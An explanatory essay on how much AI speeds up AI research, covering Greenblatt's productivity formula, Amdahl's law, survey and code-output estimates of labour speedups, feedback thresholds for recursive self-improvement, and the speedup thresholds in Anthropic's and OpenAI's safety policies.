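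Greenblatt finds it hard to convert the *share of work done by AI*, such as the percentage of code it writes, into a speedup, partly because people may spend a lot of time learning enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do. He thinks AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than a 10x serial acceleration.

In June, Anthropic clarified that the poll had asked about output on the kinds of projects people would have been working on regardless, which should exclude most work like the 800 fixes. The answer is therefore probably closer to serial labour acceleration than to acceleration of current work. But someone who runs several AI agents at once might reasonably answer "four times" because they feel as though they have three assistants, and that would be parallel acceleration. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below 4.

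### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt takes the 4 as serial labour acceleration and works out what it would do to AI progress. He begins with a case where the answer is simple. If a company's staff worked *X* times as fast, and it also had *X* times as much computing power for experiments, its research would go *X* times as fast. To find out what happens when only the staff speed up, he uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard way in economics of combining two inputs:

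algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour and compute are both measured relative to the company without AI. The exponents add up to 1, so multiplying both inputs by *X* multiplies progress by *X*. The result, called the progress multiplier, is the speed of research at that moment, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. With labour at 4 and compute unchanged at 1, algorithmic progress is 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast.

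Greenblatt then estimates that two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and one third from larger training runs, which AI help does not speed up. The overall pace ratio is therefore

2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3 × 1 ≈ 1.75

So a company whose staff work four times as fast improves its AI 1.75 times as fast. To double the overall pace, the threshold Anthropic set in its policy, algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. That requires a labour speedup of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3.

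The formula's weak point is its labour exponent. Greenblatt says exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 are also somewhat plausible and that the choice makes a big difference. The table applies his formula to all three exponents.

| Labour exponent | Algorithmic progress at 4x labour | Overall pace at 4x labour | Labour speedup needed to double the overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 2.1 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
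| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 21 |

If the staff really were four times as fast, Anthropic had already doubled its pace in March if the exponent is 0.7, but was far from doing so if it is 0.3. Surveying the staff could not show which exponent is right. The share of progress that comes from algorithms also matters, though less. Kokotajlo and Lifland put it at half in 2025, which raises the labour speedup needed to double the pace from 5.3 to 7.4.

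Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos Preview, its published report on the model, that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the 4x uplift it had observed, or about 40x. Greenblatt was very sceptical, and in his formula a 40x labour speedup would make overall progress 5.4 times as fast. Even with an exponent of 0.3, it would more than double the pace. He reads the AI Futures Model as requiring a speedup of about 8x for a doubling. He suspects that Anthropic makes decisions using a private model with less alarming results than the public ones, and asked the company to publish it or let outsiders review it. A more innocent explanation is that the 40x refers to a future survey answer, and that Anthropic does not expect survey answers to match real speedups. Greenblatt would accept that, but wants the company to say so.

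He also doubts the figure of 4. In April he guessed, with low confidence, that the serial labour acceleration was about 1.55, and about 1.75 for research engineering alone. In his formula, 1.55 makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, similarly judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

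Forecasts depend heavily on who is right. Greenblatt wrote that if he came to believe the figure of 4, he would expect an automated coder in about 1.3 years instead of four. Most of that change would come from concluding that existing models were already much closer to automating AI research than he had thought, rather than from the faster progress itself.

### Amdahl's law and the work that stays slow

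Amdahl's law gives one reason to doubt a large labour speedup. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code and AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the same work takes 2 + 20 = 22 hours, a speedup of about 1.8. Even if the coding took no time, the work would still take 20 hours, and the speedup would be 2. A speedup of 4 requires AI to help with at least three quarters of the week. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because the people reviewing code became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it.

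The software engineer Steve Newman applied Amdahl's law to the largest multipliers in *AI 2027*, which rise from 5 to 2,000. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), he argued that such speedups are possible only if AI accelerates practically every detail of the work. For a speedup of 2,000, no more than 72 seconds of a 40-hour week's work could remain at its original speed. Newman pointed out that, besides experiments, AI research includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and many other tasks, and he expected some of this work to be hard to automate.

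Kokotajlo and Lifland had argued that better choices of experiment could make up for slow steps elsewhere. Newman replied that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late. In the comments, he imagined AI research as 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, with AI superhuman at 190 of them but no help with the other ten. Those ten would make up at least 1% of the work, so research could go at most 100 times as fast.

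Greenblatt answered that the example does not describe the AIs in *AI 2027*. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher can do everything the best human researchers do, including the ten awkward activities, and do it 30 times faster. The ceiling in Newman's example then rises from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt said that anyone arguing against speedups of that size has to argue that limits on computing power will hold the research back. He used pure mathematics as a comparison, assuming it needs no computing power. If a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians ran at a thousand times human speed, he would expect progress to be more than a thousand times as fast, however varied the work.

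In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, but the forecasters meant anyone whose work improves the models. An AI that can do all of those jobs is much harder to build, so he thought the milestones might take longer to reach. He still found the highest multipliers hard to believe, but said his intuition might be wrong.

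Greenblatt's reply works only for AI that can do every part of the research. No AI in 2026 can, so Amdahl's law applies in full to the speedups that companies now report. A correct figure for serial labour acceleration already accounts for the limit this law sets. The researcher whose coding became ten times as fast has a serial acceleration of about 1.8, because the figure covers the whole week. A company that used 10 in Greenblatt's formula would get an overall pace of 2.7 rather than the correct 1.25.

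### When labour can't replace computing power

Greenblatt's formula lets labour make up for scarce computing power without limit, so a large enough staff speedup could produce any rate of progress on the same chips. He is unsure whether this is true and mentions a more general alternative, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Its elasticity, σ, describes how easily one input can replace the other. The function is the same as Cobb-Douglas when σ is 1, and when σ is 0 the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

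With Greenblatt's weights, fixed computing power and a labour speedup of *L*, the CES function is

algorithmic progress = (0.55 × *L*^ρ + 0.45)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula becomes 1 / (0.45 + 0.55/*L*). This is Amdahl's law again, where computing power is the 45% of the job that never gets faster. Algorithmic progress can then be at most 2.2 times as fast, and overall progress at most 1.8 times, even if the staff work infinitely fast. The table keeps Greenblatt's other assumptions and changes only the elasticity.

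| Elasticity | Overall pace at 1.55x labour | At 4x labour | At 40x labour | Labour speedup needed to double the overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.18 | 1.76 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.17 | 1.62 | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 1.47 | 1.8 | impossible |

The elasticity hardly matters at Greenblatt's own estimate of the speedup, but at a speedup of 40 it largely determines the result. Anthropic's claim that a doubling would take an uplift of around 40 is correct if the elasticity is about 0.55. So the claim could be true of real labour speedups, but only if better research can do little to save computing power.

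Greenblatt leans towards Cobb-Douglas, at least for increases of less than thirtyfold. In the exchange with Newman, he guessed that the median employee of an AI company gets about ten times less out of the same computing power than the best one. If so, better labour replaces a great deal of computing power. One reader of Newman's follow-up proposed imagining an AI company with OpenAI's computing power but only 300 mediocre staff, who think and write code a hundred times more slowly. Such a company would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI, and the reader argued that anyone who accepts this should also expect large gains from staff who are much faster and better. That does not follow if the CES function has a low elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, making staff a hundred times slower makes algorithmic progress about 55 times slower, while making them a hundred times faster only doubles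 it.

Computing power will also grow. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out in a July 2026 note that it is tripling every year. With a compute exponent of 0.45, that alone raises the combined input to research about 1.6-fold a year. In Kwa's example, computing power grows eightfold over two years while the labour speedup reaches 3.5. Algorithmic research then goes about five times as fast, but a company that counts only the part due to AI would report a doubling.

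### Measuring how much faster people work

The cleanest way to measure a speedup is to randomize when people may use AI. METR did this in early 2025 by randomly assigning open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without it. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. They overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same in the March poll, their estimate of 4 would correspond to a true speedup of about 2.7. There is no strong reason to expect the same error, though. Kwa attributes it partly to the developers' inexperience with AI, which does not apply to people who use Claude all day, and the models have improved greatly since then.

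Kwa reports that METR could not repeat its randomised trial with newer models because developers' preference for working with AI had become too strong. METR instead surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers, who reported a speedup of about 2. The developers' strong preference is some evidence that AI helps, but without a new trial METR has to rely on people's own estimates, which its earlier trial had shown to be unreliable.

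Anthropic's surveys also rely on such estimates. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* says that the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, who reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. In November, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median speedup of 2, with a mean above 3. The median for Mythos Preview, in March 2026, was 4. Taken at face value as serial labour acceleration, these figures of 1.5, 2 and 4 imply overall progress about 1.2, 1.3 and 1.75 times as fast. But they come from different groups of people and probably from differently worded questions, so the rise is less certain than it looks.

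Greenblatt considers careful surveys among the best available ways to measure the speedup from models that are not yet public. He would prefer answers from employees who understand the different notions of productivity and have thought about forecasting, even if they are not a representative sample. He would also like an outside organisation to ask the same questions at every company. He believed that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about it in detail would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

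Kwa's note instead uses code output to estimate the speedup. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If a Cobb-Douglas function combines coding and other work, a researcher's total output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The note gives Kwa's own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

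One might expect the result to depend heavily on how well extra code can stand in for other research work. Kwa shows that it hardly does:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speedup of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Speedup of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

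If extra code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. They would then produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free a lot of time for other work. If extra code is very useful, researchers spend most of their time on it, so a much smaller coding speedup explains the eightfold output. The two effects nearly cancel out, though Kwa notes that this is partly luck, since they cancel best when output has grown about 7.4-fold. The figures also rule out the extreme case in which code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, because with half the week going to other work, code output could then have doubled at most.

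The larger uncertainty is whether the new code is as valuable as the old. AI may speed up routine code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI code may also be wordier. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4, which lowers the estimate to about 2. Some of the new code is also barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. People may also write more code because it has become more fun. Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, and notes that AI help with tasks other than coding would raise it.

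Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 was three months older, which explains little of the gap. Anthropic's code output was already 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter, which gives a speedup of 2.4 by the simplest version of Kwa's method. The assumption about how much of their time researchers used to spend coding matters more. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median answer among people he asked. If the share was 30%, and the wordiness correction is right, the same method gives 4.4^0.3, or about 1.56. So we can't tell from the growth in code whether Anthropic's researchers are one and a half times as fast or two and a half times.

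Kwa expects the pace of algorithmic research to double at a labour speedup of around 3.5. Greenblatt uses the same exponents but gets 5.3, because that figure is for doubling the pace of overall AI progress, a third of which comes from larger training runs. By Greenblatt's measure, Kwa's central estimate of a 2.5 times labour speedup makes AI progress about 1.4 times as fast.

### Shares of work are not multipliers

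In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

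In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. It shows that Anthropic's staff hand over far more work to Claude than they did at the start of the year, but not how much faster the work goes.

The same index value can correspond to different speedups. Suppose the percentages are shares of the hours the work would take people without AI. If supervising the 26% takes half as long as doing it by hand, and collaboration on the rest saves no time, then 13 + 74 = 87 of every 100 hours remain, and the staff work 1.15 times as fast. If the 26% instead needs almost no supervision, and collaboration makes another 64% of the work twice as fast, then 32 + 10 = 42 hours remain, and the staff work 2.4 times as fast.

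A share is also a poor measure of speed because changes in the share aren't proportional to changes in speed. Under the first set of assumptions, the rise from under 1% to 26% made the staff only about 15% faster. But if AI completely takes over 90% of the work, people can go at most ten times as fast, and another nine points, to 99%, raises that limit to a hundred times.

The share is difficult to measure. Anthropic worked it out from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate work AI produced is risky. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose using several measures of automation together, including capital's share of spending on AI research. They argue that existing data, mostly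 tests of what models can do, may not reflect how much companies actually automate.

*Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in September, measures how much the company's researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an AI agent running) for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher by agent usage was now using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

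eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Adding it to 1 therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has the equivalent of 4.1 times its research staff. An agent's hour is often worth less than a researcher's. In the preceding six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced. Even if the hours were worth the same, the gain would be parallel labour acceleration, which is worth less than the same factor of speed.

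OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress than hours of agent time, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot over the same period, so AI help can't explain all of the increase. OpenAI says overall progress probably won't speed up as much as these numbers have, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and computing power may become a tighter limit.

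## Whether self-improvement has a critical feedback strength

The speedups that companies report measure how fast research goes at one moment, not how much each gain in AI adds to the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment and considered it the key issue. Even if AI's contribution to research rises gradually, the process may at some point start to sustain itself, like the chain reaction in Yudkowsky's uranium example.

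Suppose a lab makes its AI 10% better, and each gain causes a further gain *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.5, the 10% gain brings another 5%, then 2.5%, and the total approaches 20%. If *k* is 1.2, the gains are 10%, 12%, 14.4% and 17.3%, and they keep growing as long as *k* stays above 1. The *critical feedback strength* is the value of *k* above which each gain causes a larger one, which is 1 in this example.

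The early gains barely change when *k* passes 1. The first six add up to 58.5% at 0.99 and 61.5% at 1.01, a difference that no existing measure of AI would pick up. But at 0.99 the sum eventually levels off at 1,000%, while at 1.01 it has no limit. So a lab can cross a real threshold as AI's contribution rises smoothly, without seeing much change at the time.

### How the loops add up

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out where this threshold lies for AI research. It represents the research process as a graph, with an arrow from each input to its output. Each arrow's strength, called its *elasticity*, is the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same.

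One elasticity measures how strongly the algorithmic efficiency a lab has already reached affects the amount of new efficiency it adds in a year. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this elasticity is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find, so steady growth takes more and more research. AI adds what Cunningham and colleagues call the *core feedback loop*, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds more improvements to the algorithms.

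The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of separate loops add up. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms directly raises the amount added each year by 0.3%. It also makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the amount added by another 0.3%. The core loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the total is 0.9. Because the total is below 1, the amount added each year grows more slowly than the stock it adds to, so percentage growth slows down unless somebody supplies more researchers or chips. If each 1% of capability instead raises the amount added by 0.4%, the core loop has a strength of 0.8 and the total is 1.1. Growth then speeds up even with the same staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration*.

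The equivalent of the first example's *k* here is the core loop's value divided by 1 minus the direct arrow's value. This is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, in the first case and 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, in the second.

In other feedback loops, capable AI earns revenue that pays for chips and data, which make the next AI more capable. These loops add to the total feedback, so the whole system could be above the critical strength even if the software loop alone is below it. Cunningham and colleagues leave these loops out of their estimate because they expect them to be slower.

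They also separate *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into further self-improvement. An AI could therefore keep getting better at optimizing training code, where a computer can check every result, without improving as much at work that is harder to check. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms would have to keep improving them at a rate that did not fall off too quickly.

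An acceleration may also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing power that process needs, training would become only twice as efficient. The feedback might be well above the critical strength at the start and close to zero at the end.

### The estimate of 15% per point

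Cunningham and colleagues quantify the core loop by measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

They multiply three quantities. The first is the return to research, which is how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. They set this at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much the ECI rises when algorithms improve. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more training compute, and they estimate from past models that a 1% increase in either adds about 0.065 points.

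They have almost no direct evidence of the remaining quantity, how much an extra ECI point adds to research effort, but they can calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. If 1% better algorithms add 0.065 points, those 0.065 points have to add at least 1% to research effort, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

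Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they estimated in the March poll, the gain averages 9% per point, which is below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, and they think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They add that the feedback appears to be getting stronger, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

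The 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also lists a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that counts improvements at every stage of development and puts progress at tenfold a year. With that figure and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort has achieved less, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

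An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the median speedup in Anthropic's surveys rose from 2 to 4. At 14 points a year, the best models gained about 4.7 points in those four months, so the speedup grew by 16% per point, roughly the threshold. This is weak evidence that Anthropic reached the critical strength, because the two surveys had different respondents and Mythos Preview may have scored more than 4.7 points above its predecessor. But the answer does depend on which months one averages over.

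In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the most uncertain part of the model is how capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a closely related threshold by asking what happens to a small extra gain in AI capability. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which in epidemiology is how many people each infected person goes on to infect. His version is

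*R* = χ × *a* / σ

Here *a* is how much a step in capability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. The *operational closure*, χ, is the fraction of that gain that makes it through review, testing and training into the next model. The *hardening rate*, σ, is how much productivity falls with each step because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

Suppose a step in capability could raise research productivity by 8%, but half of that gain is lost because people cannot review the AI's work fast enough. The remaining problems have also become 5% harder. *R* is then 0.5 × 8 / 5 = 0.8. If the company clears its review backlog so that three quarters of the gain gets through, *R* rises to 1.2 and crosses the critical value, with no change in the AI. The number of people involved does not matter in itself. A lab where staff quickly check and adopt the AI's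 ideas can have a higher *R* than one where AI works alone and most of its output fails the tests.

The pace of research does not appear in the formula. A company that doubles its research budget reaches the next improvement sooner, but it also uses up the easy ones sooner, and in Burtsev's basic model the two effects cancel out. Money and people alone can therefore produce rapid progress even when *R* is below 1.

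*R* can also be above 1 without anyone noticing. Gains must go through a full development cycle before they can cause further gains, and when *R* is just above 1, each round of gains is only slightly larger than the last. With an *R* of 1.2 and a half-year cycle, Burtsev's equations imply that an extra gain takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much the company spends, so this would look like ordinary progress for a year or more.

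Burtsev simulates the effect of different values of *a*. He set "AGI" and "ASI" at 50% and 80% of the way to the limit of the current research approach, and chose a baseline that reaches AGI in 24 years without feedback. The highest value of *R* in the table follows from his formula, and the years are his results.

| Recursive gain *a* | Highest *R* | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
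| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the third row, *R* rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before AGI. It is about 0.75 at AGI and still falling, yet the step from AGI to ASI takes 12 years instead of 72. So feedback can shorten a transition sixfold while staying below the critical strength throughout. Burtsev chose the values of *a* and the other inputs as assumptions that would produce different kinds of behaviour, so the table does not predict dates. It does show that *R* passing 1 need not be the most important event.

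He also models several organisations that learn from each other. Suppose each of two labs has an *R* of 0.7 from its own work, and improvements at the other lab add 0.4. Each lab is below the critical value alone, but together they have an *R* of 1.1, which is above it. A lab that measured only its own feedback loop would miss the 0.4 that comes from the other lab.

### Returns to software research

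A *software intelligence explosion* is a runaway improvement in AI that needs no additional chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that one is possible once AI can do all of the research. They rely on historical data about how much human research effort has improved algorithms.

The strength of the feedback is usually written *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. When AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling software quality also doubles the research labour. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the extra labour is more than enough to produce the next doubling in the same time as the last, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

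The best data come from computer vision, where Epoch AI's analysis gives an *r* of about 1.4. Applying this figure to automated research requires several corrections. Human researchers also had growing amounts of computing power, so some of the progress came from hardware, which lowers *r*. But better software can make each AI researcher smarter as well as cheaper to run, which raises it. Davidson's later median is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The historical evidence thus makes an acceleration somewhat more likely than not, but *r* could be well above or below 1.

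Even if *r* is above 1, research may accelerate only slowly. At Davidson's median values, each doubling of software raises the pace of research by 23% through the extra labour and lowers it by 16% because ideas become harder to find, for a net gain of 3.5%. Software would have to double 20 times, becoming a million times as good, before the pace doubled. Most of the speed in such a scenario comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research, which Davidson expects to make software progress about 8 times as fast. The feedback then determines whether progress stays that fast.

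*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions (2026)* adds the time each trip around the loop takes, which it calls the *generation time*. Models with an *r* above 1 usually predict that AI capability would become infinite by some finite date. That cannot happen if each round takes a fixed time, such as three months to train a new model, however much each round improves the AI. The rounds would have to keep getting shorter. Even faster-than-exponential growth can continue indefinitely without capability becoming infinite by a finite date.

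### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

Eth and Davidson consider two obstacles to a software-only explosion. Training a model from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often takes a lot of computing power. They reply that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the runs could get progressively faster as the software improved.

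The reply works only if skilled labour can make up for scarce computing power. In Greenblatt's formula it always can, and a 1% increase in labour speeds up research by 0.55% however much labour there is. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the same increase speeds up research by 0.55% at first, 0.23% once labour has quadrupled, and 0.11% once it has grown tenfold. A loop that began well above the critical strength would drop below it as AI researchers multiplied. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labour substitutes for computing power from changes in their relative prices, but they, Cunningham and other colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

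Another possible limit is that many new algorithms may work only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress had been faster for the largest training runs than for small ones. If this pattern comes from the algorithms themselves, a lab with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of improvements it could use. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were working on large runs. An AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware would look for methods that suit that hardware, and it might find them.

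Some direct evidence shows that adding AI labour runs into diminishing returns. METR had an AI agent speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its results roughly levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars. This was one run on one task, and people had already looked hard for easy gains because the task is a code optimization contest.

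### Naam's factor of 5 to 10

In September 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam gave the most specific sceptical estimate, writing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly, and warns that forecasters who doubted AI progress have often been wrong.

The condition Cunningham and colleagues derived gives similar factors with lower estimates of the labour speedup. The table converts each labour speedup into research effort using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 and spreads the result over the 16 ECI points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

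| Labour speedup | Research effort gained per ECI point | How many times stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic's poll) | 4.9% | 3 |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 3.2% | 5 |
| 1.55 (Greenblatt) | 1.5% | 10 |

Naam's range is therefore reasonable as an average for the past year or so. But a self-sustaining loop may not be far off, because a factor of 5 could be made up quickly if each new model helps research more than the last.

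Some of Naam's other evidence concerns how long AI can work alone. In OpenAI's internal data, its models completed without help only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas benchmark scores suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol can reach that rate on tasks of about four hours. Naam concedes that the tasks differ. The gap is good evidence against fully autonomous research in the near future. It is weaker evidence about feedback strength, since a researcher who spends five minutes rescuing an hour of AI work may still save most of that hour.

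*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model of AI research and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find. It also reports that Dwarkesh Patel expects AI's progress in AI research to resemble its progress in mathematics, where it went from failing at addition to solving famous problems in about three years. He thinks both fields have many easy gains for a system with enough persistence. If he is right, the feedback loop may strengthen suddenly, and an average over past models would be a poor guide to the next one.

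### Measuring the strength of the loop

Speed and feedback strength are separate quantities, so a lab can have a lot of one and little of the other. A lab that makes its staff three times as fast with a single tool has a high progress multiplier, but if the tool doesn't help build a better one, the feedback is zero. Another lab might have a speedup of only 1.2 that grows with every model. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring how much each new model adds to research and comparing that with how much harder the research has become.

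One upgrade is too small a step to measure. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at 15% per ECI point and estimate 9% for the recent past, so a survey would have to detect a difference of six percentage points in productivity between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But METR's developers misjudged their own speed by a factor of 1.5. The ECI is also too imprecise, since Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, is almost three points wide.

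Errors matter less when the average covers a longer period. If the 4 in Anthropic's poll is wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the average over 16 points is between 6% and 12%, still under 15%. But at the recent pace, 16 points take about 14 months, so the average could stay below the threshold for months after the loop had passed it.

Better data would help, because outsiders don't know what share of their research budgets AI companies spend on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both. The answers would show how far staff and computing power can replace each other. They also want a randomised trial to measure how much extra capability raises productivity. A company could run one by giving a new model to half of its teams a month early.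 METR had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI, but this trial would only require the other teams to use the older model for another month.

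## Speedup thresholds in company safety policies

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a specific speedup into the policy they use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at twice the pace of AI progress the company would expect without AI help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its highest threshold, "Critical", at five times the pace of 2024. Each company also names a kind of AI that would meet the threshold regardless of the pace of progress.

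| | Anthropic | OpenAI (Critical level) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Pace of progress in AI capabilities overall | Time needed for one "generational" improvement in a model |
| Baseline | The pace expected today without significant AI help | The pace of 2024 |
| Size | 2 times | 5 times |
| Duration | None; expecting the speedup is enough | "Several months" |
| Attribution | Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part | The model has to be "causing" the improvement |
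| Kind of AI that also counts | AI that could replace all research staff at up to 5 times the cost | A superhuman research-scientist agent |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Consequence | A public account of the risks; delay only in some competitive situations | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

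### How Anthropic's line took shape

Anthropic's October 2024 policy had one threshold for AI research, which a model could reach either by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute. Before rewriting the policy in 2026, Anthropic defined this acceleration as one year's growth equal to that of two average years from 2018 to 2024. It estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year, so the required growth was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold in a single year.

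In March 2025, Anthropic split this threshold into two levels with separate safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). If a model could do entry-level research, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached this level, and the judgement was more subjective than the company liked.

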